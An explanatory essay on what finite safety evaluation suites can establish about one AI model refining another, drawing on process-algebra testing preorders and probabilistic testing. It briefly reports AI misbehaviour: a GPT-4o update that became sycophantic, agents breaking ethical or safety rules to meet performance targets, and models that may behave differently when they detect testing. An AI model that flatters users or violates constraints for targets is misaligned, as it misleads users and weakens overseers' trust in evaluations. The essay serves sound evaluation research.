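# What finite evaluation suites can establish about behavioural refinement between AI models

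## The claim that one model is at least as safe as another

One system is a behavioural refinement of another if it keeps every guarantee that the other gives. Computer scientists developed the idea for programs, where it determines whether new code can replace old code. AI developers face a similar question whenever they replace one model with another and want to say that the new one is at least as safe. They usually run an evaluation suite, a finite set of tests, on both models and compare the results. What the comparison can establish depends on the meaning of "at least as safe", which can refer to several claims of very different strength.

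Suppose an online shop for household goods is thinking of replacing its customer-service assistant (the incumbent) with one built on a newer model (the candidate). The shop's engineers write 500 safety prompts: requests for other people's addresses, attempts to talk the assistant into refunds that the rules don't allow, and questions about mixing bleach with other cleaners. They run every prompt once on each assistant, and both assistants pass all 500.

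The engineers now know that, in one run of each prompt, the graders marked no reply from either assistant as a failure. The two assistants may still have replied differently, since two quite different replies can both pass. If the assistants sample their replies at random, a second run of the same 500 prompts might produce failures. The prompts are also a tiny fraction of what customers could type. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 twenty-word messages, though nearly all of them are gibberish, and real conversations run longer than that.

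### Behaviour, tests and specifications

A model's behaviour is a map from each possible interaction history to a probability distribution over outputs. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), a preprint on comparing AI agents, writes the map as π(a | h), the probability that an agent takes action a after the external history h. The history contains the task and everything that has since passed between the agent and its environment, but not the agent's system prompt, reasoning or plans. For the shop's assistant, h is the conversation so far and whatever the order database has returned, and a is the next reply or database call. A deterministic model puts probability 1 on a single output after each history. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses almost the same map but adds a second argument for other information available to the model, such as signs that somebody is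 testing it.

On this definition, two assistants with nothing in common internally can have the same behaviour, and one model can behave differently in two products. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) separates the model from the system around it because safety guardrails and access to tools change what the whole system does. So the shop should compare the two assistants as customers will use them, with prompts, filters and refund tool in place. Below, "model" means this whole system.

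A test is an interaction with a model that ends in pass or fail under a fixed scoring rule. An evaluation suite is a finite set of tests with their scoring rules and a sampling protocol, which sets the number of runs per prompt, the randomness settings and any length limit. Xia and colleagues define a test case by its inputs, procedure and expected outcome. For a model with random outputs, the definition must also include the sampling protocol, because a suite that runs each prompt once is different from one that runs each prompt fifty times.

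The scoring rule can decide which of two models looks safer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put twelve models to work in 40 simulated workplace scenarios that pit a performance target against ethical, legal or safety rules. A panel of models then graded every run from 0 (safe) to 5. If a grade of 3 or more counts as a failure, Llama-4-Maverick failed 16.2% of its runs and GPT-5.5 failed 21.2%. By mean grade the order reverses, with 1.68 for Llama-4-Maverick and 0.71 for GPT-5.5. (The first gap could easily be chance, at about 80 runs per model. Still, a developer who had fixed only that rule would have ranked the two the other way round.)

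A specification describes which behaviours are permitted. In its simplest form, it gives a set of permitted outputs for each history. Developers write their actual specifications in prose, so somebody has to judge whether a given reply complies.

### Four claims

The refinement literature is about programs, and its definitions need adapting before they fit a chat assistant. The version here is such an adaptation and not a standard definition. Write poss(M, h) for the set of outputs that model M can give after history h. "The candidate is at least as safe" may then mean any of the following:

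- **The candidate equals the incumbent.** After every history the two give the same outputs with the same probabilities.
- **The candidate refines the incumbent.** After every history h, poss(candidate, h) ⊆ poss(incumbent, h).
- **The candidate refines the specification.** After every history, all the candidate's possible outputs are permitted ones.
- **The candidate scores at least as well on average.** Over some stated collection of prompts, its mean score is no lower than the incumbent's.

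The subset condition preserves the incumbent's guarantees that it never gives a certain reply after a certain history. If the candidate's possible replies after that history are all among the incumbent's, the candidate never gives that reply either. If the candidate can give even one reply that the incumbent cannot, the guarantee ruling out that extra reply no longer holds.

One of these claims can hold while another fails, as an example with three prompts from a shop's customers shows: a refund request after the deadline, a request for another customer's address, and a question about mixing two cleaning products. Each output is a proper reply (1 point), which deals with the request within the shop's rules, a hand-over (half a point), which passes the customer to human staff, or a breach (0 points), which breaks the rules. The specification permits proper replies and hand-overs. Where a cell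 lists two outputs, the model gives each one half the time.

| Model | Late refund | Someone's address | Mixing cleaners | Mean score | Claims that hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | proper or hand-over | proper | hand-over or breach | 0.67 | (baseline) |
| Copy | proper or hand-over | proper | hand-over or breach | 0.67 | equals incumbent; refines incumbent; average |
| Narrowed | hand-over | proper | breach | 0.50 | refines incumbent |
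| Cautious | hand-over | hand-over | hand-over | 0.50 | refines specification |
| High scorer | proper | proper or breach | proper | 0.83 | average |
| Repaired | proper | proper | hand-over | 0.83 | refines incumbent; refines specification; average |

The high scorer and the repaired model have the same mean score, so comparing means cannot distinguish them. Yet the high scorer has started giving out addresses half the time, while the repaired model has stopped giving dangerous advice about cleaners.

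The narrowed model refines the incumbent even though it always gives the dangerous advice that the incumbent gave half the time. This is because the incumbent never guaranteed a safe reply to that prompt, and sets of possible outputs ignore how often each output occurs. The subset condition, read literally, also rules out hardly anything, because a language model that samples its replies gives some tiny probability to almost any string. A usable version needs probabilities and a tolerance (the largest worsening that the shop agrees to accept).

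Refinement is a preorder: every model refines itself, and if C refines B and B refines A, then C refines A. The second property makes the relation useful to a developer with a long line of releases. If the first release refined the specification and each later one refined its predecessor, the latest still refines the specification. As *Theory of Programs* (2015) points out, two different programs can refine each other, and programmers then treat them as equivalent. Behavioural equivalence is therefore refinement in both directions, relative to a stated class of tests. When refinement compares sets of possible outputs, this equivalence is weaker than the equality in the list above, because two models can share all their possible replies but give them with different probabilities. A preorder can also leave two systems unranked, as it does the incumbent and the cautious model, because each can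 give a reply that the other cannot. An average ranks any two models, which is part of its appeal.

In the shop example, 500 passes on each side make the average claim true of those 500 runs. Extending it to customers' messages in general requires a statistical argument, which is called non-inferiority if it uses a tolerance. The first three claims cover every history. A single breach by the candidate would refute the claim that it refines the specification, but no number of passes on these prompts can by itself show how the candidate would behave on prompts that nobody ran.

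### Better averages and lost answers

Real updates can resemble the high scorer. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) ran old and new versions of small open models on the same questions, with one deterministic answer per question. Between Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark rose by 14.2 percentage points, but the new version got wrong 217 of the 880 questions that the old one had answered correctly. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, while 277 correct answers turned wrong and, by subtraction, about 260 wrong ones turned right.

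A negative flip is an answer that goes from right to wrong in an update. Papers calculate flip rates with different denominators, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless the denominator is given. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the total number of questions, which gives 7.2% for the Gemma update. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of questions the old model got right and report 24.7%. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on keeping model versions compatible, describes a related measure, the share of the old model's correct answers that stay correct, which is 75.3% here.

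These figures come from tests of knowledge, not safety. Some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses, since the old Gemma got fewer than a third of the questions right. On school mathematics, where guessing rarely works, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers. Lost lucky guesses still count against a refinement claim, however, because a deterministic incumbent answers those questions correctly every time and the candidate does not.

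The best matched safety comparison is by Li and colleagues, who also ran the predecessors of nine of their models on the same 40 scenarios. The failure rate rose in four product families and fell in five. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. The scenarios are synthetic stress tests, and Li and colleagues say that the benchmark supports regression testing between versions but not general safety certification. Even so, the results show that a new model cannot be assumed to match its predecessor's safety record.

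A model can perform well on average and still depart from its specification, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The update had mostly done well on offline evaluations, and the few users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, found it noticeably more sycophantic (it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger), and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, although the company's specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages it. The account gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how well the update did on the evaluations.

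### Why refinement has a direction

*Mechanically Proving Determinacy of Hierarchical Block Diagram Translations* (2016) gives a small example of refinement. One program may set x to 1, 2 or 3, and another may set it only to 1 or 3. The second refines the first and can replace it in any context. Replacing the second with the first is unsafe, because the surrounding code may depend on x never being 2.

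In *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhacements* (2016), one specification refines another when it covers more inputs and leaves less choice on the inputs that the other already covered. In the paper's example, the original relation covers inputs 1 and 2 and allows three outputs for each. The refined relation keeps two of the three and also covers inputs 0 and 3, where any output is acceptable because the original did not cover them. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) similarly allows a compiled matrix multiplication to crash on matrices of mismatched sizes if the original would crash on them. A candidate model can therefore count as a refinement even if it behaves badly on inputs where the incumbent already does. *Theory of Programs* notes that an infeasible program, one that no machine could run, refines every specification, and the paper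 therefore requires an implementation to be feasible. The counterpart for a chat assistant is one that never replies, which the shop can exclude by counting silence as an output and forbidding it.

A test for equality can show that two models behave differently, but not which one is safer. Equality is the right goal for some purposes, as when chip designers want the final circuit to do exactly what the design description does. But a shop replacing an assistant that gives bad advice about cleaning products wants the new model to behave differently, and an equality test would reject a model that fixed the problem. Updates can also change behaviour in either direction. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. Whether fewer refusals make a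 model less safe depends on which requests it now accepts.

Requiring the candidate to refine the incumbent can also be too strict. Suppose the candidate gives a proper reply to the question about cleaners. The incumbent only ever handed over or breached, so the reply is a new output and refinement fails, even though any shop would welcome the change. *Programming Without Refining* (2018) shows that one program refines another if and only if it is at least as correct with respect to every specification. That includes specifications nobody wants, such as one that demands a hand-over whenever a customer mentions bleach. The shop cares about its own specification, so it can use a weaker relation, which the paper calls relative correctness. Under this relation, the candidate must be right wherever the incumbent was right, and each negative flip is a counterexample.

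Another way to weaken refinement is to keep only the guarantees that a stated class of tests can detect. Computer scientists call the resulting ordering a testing preorder, and they distinguish tests that a system may pass from tests it must pass.

### Behaviour and aims

All four claims concern what a model does. People often want a safety evaluation to also support the claim that the model has acceptable aims, or at least an accurate picture of the world, but its behaviour may not reveal either.

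Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average results. The AI might have either of two internal models of its patients. Both predict the same frequencies for everything an observer sees, including that treatment 1 works for three patients in five and treatment 0 for two in five, so the AI picks treatment 1 with either model. The models differ for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. By their definitions, the first predicts that treatment 1 will work for four of these patients in five and treatment 0 for one in five, so the AI still picks treatment 1. The second predicts two in five for treatment 1 and four in five for treatment 0, so the AI switches. An observer could not have predicted which would happen from any record of the AI's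 earlier choices.

In that example the aim stays fixed and the beliefs differ. Aims are no easier to infer from behaviour. Santos-Grueiro calls two hypotheses about a model's alignment behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they assign the same probabilities to everything the evaluator could record. No rule that uses only that record can then do better than guessing between them. The paper is a single-author preprint, but this step follows from the definition alone. However, Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which past behaviour does rule out some future choices, assuming that the AI acts optimally on its internal model.

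A refinement claim over all histories requires no assumptions about the candidate's aims. If the candidate gives only permitted replies after every history, the shop has its guarantee, whatever process produces those replies. But the shop's engineers have seen replies to only 500 prompts, so they must assume something about that process to draw any conclusion about other prompts.

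## Testing preorders: ordering systems by the tests they pass

A testing preorder ranks one system at least as high as another if the first passes every test that the second passes. De Nicola and Hennessy (1984), in *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, worked out the theory for concurrent programs, which exchange messages with other programs while they run. A function from inputs to outputs describes everything that matters about a sequential program except its efficiency. It leaves out too much about a concurrent program, because the program's surroundings can intervene while it runs, so De Nicola and Hennessy described such programs by their test results. *Thirty-five years of "Testing Equivalences for Processes" (TCS edition)* (2019) traces the idea to Leibniz, who held that two mathematical objects are equal if no test can distinguish them.

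In a customer-service chat, too, each message can depend on the reply before it, so the theory carries over fairly well. But De Nicola and Hennessy wrote about processes in a small formal language, and no published work seems to apply their preorders to language models by name. Everything below about shop assistants is therefore an adaptation of their theory.

### Processes, observers and runs

In this theory, a process is anything that performs actions. An observer is a process that can also perform one special action, ω, to report success. De Nicola and Hennessy write both in CCS (the Calculus of Communicating Systems), Robin Milner's notation for concurrent processes. Only three pieces of it are needed here:

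- a.p performs the action a and then continues as p.
- p + q continues either as p or as q.
- A process and an observer perform an action together, as a handshake. If one of them offers a and the other doesn't, a cannot happen.

The observer for the test "a then b" offers a, then b, and then performs ω. (CCS writes it ā.b̄.ω, with a bar over the observer's half of each handshake.)

To test a process, one runs it alongside an observer. A run is a sequence of joint states of the two, and it succeeds if it reaches a state in which the observer can perform ω. A process and observer can have many runs, since either may have choices to make. *A unifying approach to probabilistic testing equivalences* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) restates the theory with runs that stop only when the observer can report success or when no further internal step is possible, and some runs never stop. A process therefore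 can't fail a test merely because the run was cut short. Real evaluation suites do cut runs short, so their scoring rules have to cover conversations that hit the length limit.

De Nicola and Hennessy record the outcome of a test as a set that contains ⊤ if at least one run succeeds and ⊥ if at least one run does not. The three possible outcomes are therefore {⊤}, {⊤, ⊥} and {⊥}. An unsuccessful run counts as ⊥ whether it gets stuck or goes on forever.

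### May and must

Two ways of passing follow from these sets. Process p *may* pass observer o if some run succeeds, so that the result set contains ⊤. It *must* pass o if every run succeeds, so that the result set is exactly {⊤}. Each gives a preorder:

- p ⊑may q if, for every observer o, whenever p may pass o, q may pass o.
- p ⊑must q if, for every observer o, whenever p must pass o, q must pass o.

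System q is above system p in the may preorder if q can pass every test that p can pass. It is above p in the must preorder if q is certain to pass every test that p is certain to pass. Each test that p is certain to pass is a guarantee about p's behaviour, so p ⊑must q is the formal counterpart of "q refines p".

The choice of success action is not essential. The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) also works out a version in which success means that the process and its test eventually stop. "May pass" then means that some run stops, and "must pass" means that every run does.

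*Thirty-five years* describes possible failure as immaterial under the may preorder and catastrophic under the must preorder, where a process that might fail a test is as bad as one that always fails it. In the shop's table of models, the must preorder therefore cannot separate the incumbent from the narrowed model on a test that forbids breaches in answer to the question about cleaners, because neither is guaranteed to pass. The may preorder can separate them, because only the incumbent ever passes. De Nicola and Hennessy also define a third preorder, which requires both relations to hold. It ranks a process that always fails a test lowest, one that sometimes passes higher, and one that always passes highest.

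### A process that commits too early

The standard example uses two processes that can perform exactly the same sequences of actions:

- the open process, a.(b + c), performs a and is then ready for either b or c
- the early process, a.b + a.c, has two ways of performing a, one of which leaves it ready only for b and the other only for c.

A trace is a sequence of actions that a process can perform from its start, whether or not it can continue afterwards. Both processes have the empty trace and the traces a, ab and ac.

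Under the test "a then b", the open process has only one run. It synchronises with the observer on a, is then ready for b or c, and synchronises on b, after which the observer performs ω. The open process's result set is {⊤}. The early process has a second run, in which it takes the a that leads to c. The observer then offers b while the process offers c, so the run stops before ω. The early process's result set is therefore {⊤, ⊥}. So the open process must pass the test, while the early process only may pass it, and the early process does not refine the open one.

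Refinement does hold the other way round, because the early process can match every run of the open process with any observer o, with o going through the same states. It takes the same steps up to the handshake on a. There it takes the branch a.b if the run later includes a handshake on b, a.c if the run later includes a handshake on c, and either branch if the run includes neither. If the early process must pass o, all its runs with o succeed, so all the open process's runs with o succeed as well.

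The may preorder cannot separate the two processes. The twins show that the early process may pass any test that the open process may pass. The converse holds because the open process can follow either branch of the early one. More generally, De Nicola and Hennessy prove that p ⊑may q holds exactly when every trace of p is also a trace of q.

The open process lets the observer choose between b and c, while the early process makes the choice itself, at a moment when the observer can't influence it. In *CCS without τ's*, De Nicola and Hennessy call the meaning of "+" somewhat unclear and replace it with two operators, one for choices the process makes internally and one for choices it leaves to its surroundings.

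The shop could build both. Let a be a customer giving the order number for a broken kettle, b a refund, and c a replacement. The open assistant takes the order number and then arranges whichever of the two the customer asks for. The early assistant opens either the refund form or the replacement form as soon as it has the order number, and it can't switch afterwards. If the shop logs only completed steps, both assistants can leave the same records: an order number alone, or an order number followed by a refund or a replacement. An engineer therefore can't distinguish the assistants by the kinds of record they leave. But every customer who wants a refund gets one from the open assistant, while some customers of the early assistant get stuck because it has already opened the wrong form.

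One objection is that a stuck chat assistant still says something, such as "I can't issue a refund here". If the log includes that reply, the early assistant has a transcript that the open assistant could never produce, so comparing transcripts reveals the difference. The pair therefore illustrates a problem with incomplete records. A suite that scores only finished tasks, or drops the runs that timed out, misses the same differences as a log of completed steps.

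### Which way round safety goes

It is tempting to assume that the safer system is always the higher one. Whether it is depends on what ω marks.

Suppose the observer is an attacker who tries to get another customer's address and performs ω after getting it. The may preorder then ranks an assistant higher the more attacks can succeed against it, so a safe candidate has to be below the incumbent. If ω instead marks a kept guarantee, such as a refund to a customer with a valid claim, the candidate has to be above the incumbent in the must preorder.

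| ω marks | Required relation | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a harm | candidate ⊑may incumbent | any attack that can succeed against the candidate could already succeed against the incumbent |
| a kept guarantee | incumbent ⊑must candidate | anything that customers could count on from the incumbent, they can count on from the candidate |

*The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (van Glabbeek, 2010) derives the same two relations from the properties that a replacement must preserve. A safety property in this literature requires that something bad never happens. Formally, it is a set B of forbidden finite traces, and a process has the property if none of its traces is in B. Van Glabbeek looked for the most permissive preorder that preserves every such property, including when the process is part of a larger system. Under that preorder, q can replace p exactly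 when every trace of q is a trace of p.

For the core of the proof, first suppose every trace of q is also a trace of p. Then q avoids every forbidden trace that p avoids. Conversely, suppose q satisfies every safety property that p satisfies, and let B be the set of all traces that p lacks. Since p satisfies the safety property given by B, so does q, and therefore q has no trace that p lacks. The resulting preorder is the reverse of the may preorder, which van Glabbeek explains by reading ω as a report of failure.

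A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. De Nicola and Hennessy's must preorder is the most permissive preorder that preserves all liveness properties.

The harm relation is not enough by itself, because a process that does nothing has only the empty trace and so counts as a safe replacement for anything. The must preorder rejects it as a replacement for the open process, because it never completes a refund. But the must preorder fails to distinguish some processes that can run forever. Chen and colleagues compare a process that can perform action a but might instead fall into an endless loop, one that can keep looping but could perform a at any time, and one that only loops. All three are equivalent under must, since each has an endless run without success. By that standard, an assistant that very occasionally gets caught in an endless cycle of database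 calls ranks no higher than one that only ever cycles through those calls.

One remedy is should-testing, which *Fair Testing* (Rensink and Vogler, 2005) uses to characterise a preorder that preserves liveness. A process passes a test if, whatever has happened so far, it can still succeed. The process that could perform *a* at any time passes a test for *a*, but the one that might get stuck in the loop forever does not.

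Van Glabbeek describes a different gap, which involves properties of the form "if one thing happens, another will eventually follow". He calls these conditional liveness properties. Suppose one assistant always ships the goods after charging a customer's card, and another charges the card and never ships. If both might also idle forever before doing anything, must testing treats them as equivalent, although only the second can charge a customer without ever shipping the goods. Van Glabbeek left a testing theory for such properties to later work. In practice, the shop can set a deadline, so that "charged, and nothing shipped within twenty steps" becomes a forbidden finite trace and the harm relation covers it.

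Deadlines also simplify the must requirement. If every run ends in an explicit pass or fail, "must pass" means the same as "cannot fail", so the requirement is that wherever the incumbent cannot fail, the candidate cannot fail either. Equivalently, wherever the candidate can fail, the incumbent could already fail, which is the harm requirement with failure as the harm. The two rows of the table are therefore one condition for the tests that developers actually run. They differ in CCS because a stuck or endless run produces no verdict.

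The must preorder is also connected to the subset condition used earlier for refinement, under which the candidate's possible outputs after each history are among the incumbent's. Suppose that an assistant always gives some output (silence counts as one), that every test has a turn limit, and that a scoring rule may mark any set of complete transcripts as passes. If the incumbent could produce every transcript the candidate can, given the same messages, then the candidate must pass every test the incumbent must pass. If the candidate can produce a transcript that the incumbent cannot, then the incumbent must pass a test that sends the same customer messages and fails only that transcript, but the candidate can fail it. So the must preorder over all such tests holds exactly when the incumbent can produce every transcript the candidate can, which is the subset condition applied to every history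 the candidate can reach.

### Traces, failures and bisimulation

The class of observers determines which differences count. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, puts eleven notions of equivalence in order, from trace equivalence, which treats the most systems as equal, to bisimulation, which treats the fewest as equal. For several of them he describes an observer sitting in front of a machine that contains the process:

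- **Trace machine.** A display shows the current action. If the process gets stuck, the last action stays on the display, so the observer can't tell a stuck process from a slow one.
- **Completed trace machine.** The display goes blank when the process gets stuck.
- **Failure machine.** There is also a switch for each action, with which the observer can allow or block it.

The completed trace machine does not distinguish the open process from the early one, since both get stuck only after ab or ac. The failure machine distinguishes them by letting the observer wait for a and then allow only b. The early process sometimes stops there, and the observer records the failure pair ⟨a, {b}⟩, which means that the process performed a and then refused every action in the set {b}. The open process has no such pair.

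Failure pairs are the basis of refinement in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), Tony Hoare's language for concurrent systems. A process q refines p if every failure of q is a failure of p and every divergence of q is a divergence of p. A divergence is a trace after which the process can run forever without doing anything visible, and CSP treats a process that has diverged as capable of anything from then on. The 2010 paper by van Glabbeek shows that the must preorder is this relation extended with infinite traces, and that the extension makes no difference for the processes CSP normally considers. People who check designs with CSP tools are therefore already using the must preorder.

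De Nicola and Hennessy also found that simple observers are enough to compare two processes under must, apart from their endless runs. Each observer follows one fixed sequence of actions and then offers a fixed finite set of next actions. It reports success if the process accepts any action in the set, or if the process leaves the sequence earlier, because then the test doesn't apply. The test "after a, offer b" separates the open and early processes, while "after a, offer b or c" does not. At least in this setting, then, an evaluation suite can consist of scripted conversations. However, the theorem requires a separate observer for each combination of sequence and set, and there are usually infinitely many combinations.

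Bisimulation compares two processes step by step. Whenever one can perform an action, the other must be able to perform the same action, and the resulting states must match in the same way. This is stricter than testing. For example, adding a third branch to the early process gives a.b + a.c + a.(b + c). The new branch adds no traces or refusals, and De Nicola and Hennessy confirm that no test separates the two processes. But they are not bisimilar, because the larger process can perform a and reach a state that offers both b and c, and the early process has no matching state.

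An observer needs extra powers to detect that difference, such as the ability to copy the process after a and try b on one copy and c on the other. In the shop, a developer who can save and reload an assistant's entire state, including the form it has opened behind the scenes, could ask one copy for a refund and the other for a replacement. The early assistant would never satisfy both requests, and the assistant with the extra branch sometimes would. A customer can't do this, and resending the opening message doesn't work either, because the assistant then chooses a form afresh. De Nicola and Hennessy thought that some of the distinctions drawn by this kind of step-by-step comparison concern only a system's internal structure. Must testing looks like the better fit for a shop whose customers see only replies.

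Bisimulation is still useful for proofs. Van Glabbeek notes that much verification work aims at it because a proof of the strictest equivalence also proves all the looser ones. Cleaveland and Hennessy, in *Testing Equivalence as a Bisimulation Equivalence*, turned the testing preorders into bisimulation-style relations on suitably transformed systems, so that bisimulation algorithms can be adapted to check them. TU Berlin's *LTBT Spectroscope* takes finite process models and finds the best ways of telling them apart. These methods need an explicit description of a system's states and steps, which developers don't have for a language model.

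Cerone and Hennessy (2010), in *Process behaviour*, compare tests with formulas in a logic that describes what a process can and cannot do after each action. They find that tests capture only certain subsets of these formulas, so a precise claim outside those subsets might have no corresponding test.

These differences all vanish for deterministic processes, in which each trace leads to a single state. Van Glabbeek, in the longer version of his survey, credits David Park with observing that every equivalence in the spectrum is then the same as trace equivalence. If the shop runs its assistants so that the same conversation always gets the same reply, a record of every possible conversation would be enough to compare them under any of these notions. The only remaining difficulty is the number of possible conversations.

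If one class of observers contains another, the preorder for the larger class holds between fewer pairs of systems, because q has to do at least as well as p on more tests. An evaluation suite is a very small class of observers, so its preorder can hold between systems that fail the preorder for a larger class containing it.

### The preorder on a finite suite

De Nicola and Hennessy define their preorders for any given set of observers, so a finite one is allowed. Let T be a finite set of tests, and write pass(M) for the set of tests in T that model M must pass. The must preorder restricted to T is then

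p ⊑T q if and only if pass(p) ⊆ pass(q).

The restricted preorder is coarser than the full one. If p ⊑must q, then q must pass every test that p must pass, including those in T, so p ⊑T q. The converse can fail. Suppose T contains only the test "a then b". The open process and the process a.b both must pass it, so each refines the other on T. But the open process must also pass "a then c", which a.b cannot pass because it never offers c.

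**Adding tests can only remove pairs from the preorder.** Suppose T is part of a larger suite T′ and p ⊑T′ q. Then q keeps every guarantee of p that T′ can detect, including those that T can detect, so p ⊑T q. In the example, adding the test "a then c" rules out the claim that a.b refines the open process, but not the claim that the open process refines a.b.

**One failed test refutes refinement.** If T contains a test that p must pass and q need not, then q does not refine p, either on T or on the full set of tests. This holds regardless of the size of the suite and q's results on the other tests.

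**Passing tests in T establishes refinement only on T.** If q must pass every test in T that p must pass, then p ⊑T q by definition. This implies nothing about other tests unless we also assume something about what kind of system q is. The known finite suites that settle full refinement work only for systems from a restricted class.

A suite of 500 tests can produce at most 2^500 different sets of passes, or about 3 × 10^150. Even if each of the 10^80 twenty-word messages had only two possible replies, there would be 2^(10^80) different deterministic assistants, so most of them pass exactly the same tests as an enormous number of others.

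A perfect score makes the comparison even weaker. A candidate that passes every test in T refines every possible incumbent on T, whatever the incumbent's results, because pass(candidate) is the whole of T. So when both of the shop's assistants pass all 500 prompts, the engineers learn nothing from the suite about how the two differ. They would learn more from harder tests that at least one assistant fails.

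All of this assumes that the engineers know which tests a model must pass. From a single failed run, they learn only that the candidate can fail that test. This refutes the claim that the candidate refines the specification, provided that every behaviour the specification permits passes the test. To refute the claim that the candidate refines the incumbent, the engineers also have to know that the incumbent could not have failed, and they cannot learn that from one successful run.

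If the candidate is an exact copy of the incumbent, each breaches half the time on the earlier question about mixing cleaners. With one run each, there is a one-in-four chance that the incumbent hands over and the copy breaches, which would look like a regression even though the models are identical.

| One run of a test | What it establishes about the model | Effect on a refinement claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
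| Candidate fails | not certain to pass | refutes refinement of the specification; refutes refinement of the incumbent only if the incumbent must pass |
| Candidate passes | able to pass | refutes nothing, and shows "must pass" only for a deterministic model |
| Incumbent passes | able to pass | by itself, does not show that the incumbent gives a guarantee |
| Incumbent fails | gives no guarantee on this test | the candidate cannot violate refinement of the incumbent here |

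A deterministic model has only one possible run on each test, so "may pass" and "must pass" are equivalent, and running each test once per model is enough to determine ⊑T.

For models that sample their replies, repeating a test can reveal a failure but cannot prove that failure is impossible. Like the subset condition, the must preorder treats a very improbable reply the same as a common one. If a model could give any reply, the only tests it is certain to pass are those that no model could fail. Two such models therefore refine each other under the must preorder, even if one gives out addresses once in a billion conversations and the other in half of them. To tell them apart, a test has to measure the probability of a pass.

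## Random outputs: probabilistic tests and tolerances

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Token i with score z_i gets probability exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the marker that ends it, so every finite reply within the length limit also has a positive probability.

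A model that samples in this way may pass nearly every test and must pass hardly any. If each token of a harmful 100-token reply has probability one in a thousand, the reply has probability 10^-300, but that is enough to spoil a guarantee. (Computers round the very smallest numbers to zero, but nobody should base a safety guarantee on rounding.)

### Truncated and greedy sampling

Developers often discard unlikely tokens before sampling the next one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A reply is possible only if every one of its tokens is kept, so the model can be certain to pass some tests that it could otherwise fail.

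Small differences in probability can change the result of this comparison. Suppose that at some position the incumbent assigns tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, while the candidate assigns them 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26. Under top-2 sampling, the incumbent can produce A or B and the candidate can produce A or C. Neither model refines the other, even though the probabilities they assign to each token differ by at most 0.02.

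Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. This should make the model deterministic, but repeated runs can still differ. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between runs 7.8% of the time on average when every run used temperature 0, and 19.4% when every run used temperature 1. One known cause at temperature 0 is that hardware may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

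The paper recommends temperature 0 for safety-critical uses because it gives the most stable behaviour. But if an assistant's most probable reply is a breach, at temperature 0 it gives that breach to almost everyone who asks. If the shop tests at temperature 0 but serves its customers sampled replies, it has tested a different assistant from the one they use.

### The probability of passing

We can replace "may" and "must" with p_M(t), the probability that model M passes test t under the suite's sampling protocol. For tests with a turn limit, "may pass" means p_M(t) > 0 and "must pass" means p_M(t) = 1.

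This number exists only if everything that affects the reply is either fixed or random with fixed probabilities. In *GenOS*, a preprint on replacing parts of AI coding systems, Priami (2026) points out that a service whose behaviour depends on earlier calls has no fixed output distribution for a given prompt. For such a service, the input must also include the model version, the retrieved documents and the state of the tools.

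No one can state a probability for some choices. A staff member may approve or reject a refund, and a router may send the conversation to either of two servers with different filters. *Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti, 2014) describes the standard treatment, in which an imagined outside entity, called a scheduler, makes all such choices. Once the scheduler is fixed, only random choices remain, and the test has a single pass probability. The result of a test is therefore a set of probabilities, one for each possible scheduler. *Characterisations of Testing Preorders for a Finite Probabilistic π-Calculus* (Deng and Tiu, 2012) describes this as replacing the two original outcomes, success and failure, with the interval from 0 to 1.

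Wang and Larsen extended the may and must preorders to such sets in 1992. Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2008), in *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*, state the definitions as follows:

- p ⊑may q if, for every test, each pass probability of p is matched or exceeded by some pass probability of q.
- p ⊑must q if, for every test, each pass probability of q matches or exceeds some pass probability of p.

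For finite processes, the may preorder compares the largest probabilities in the two sets and the must preorder compares the smallest. Two processes are equivalent under either preorder if it holds in both directions. Deng and colleagues also report that p ⊑must q implies q ⊑may p for these processes. So a candidate that keeps all the incumbent's guarantees in the must sense also meets the harm requirement that no attack's highest success probability increases.

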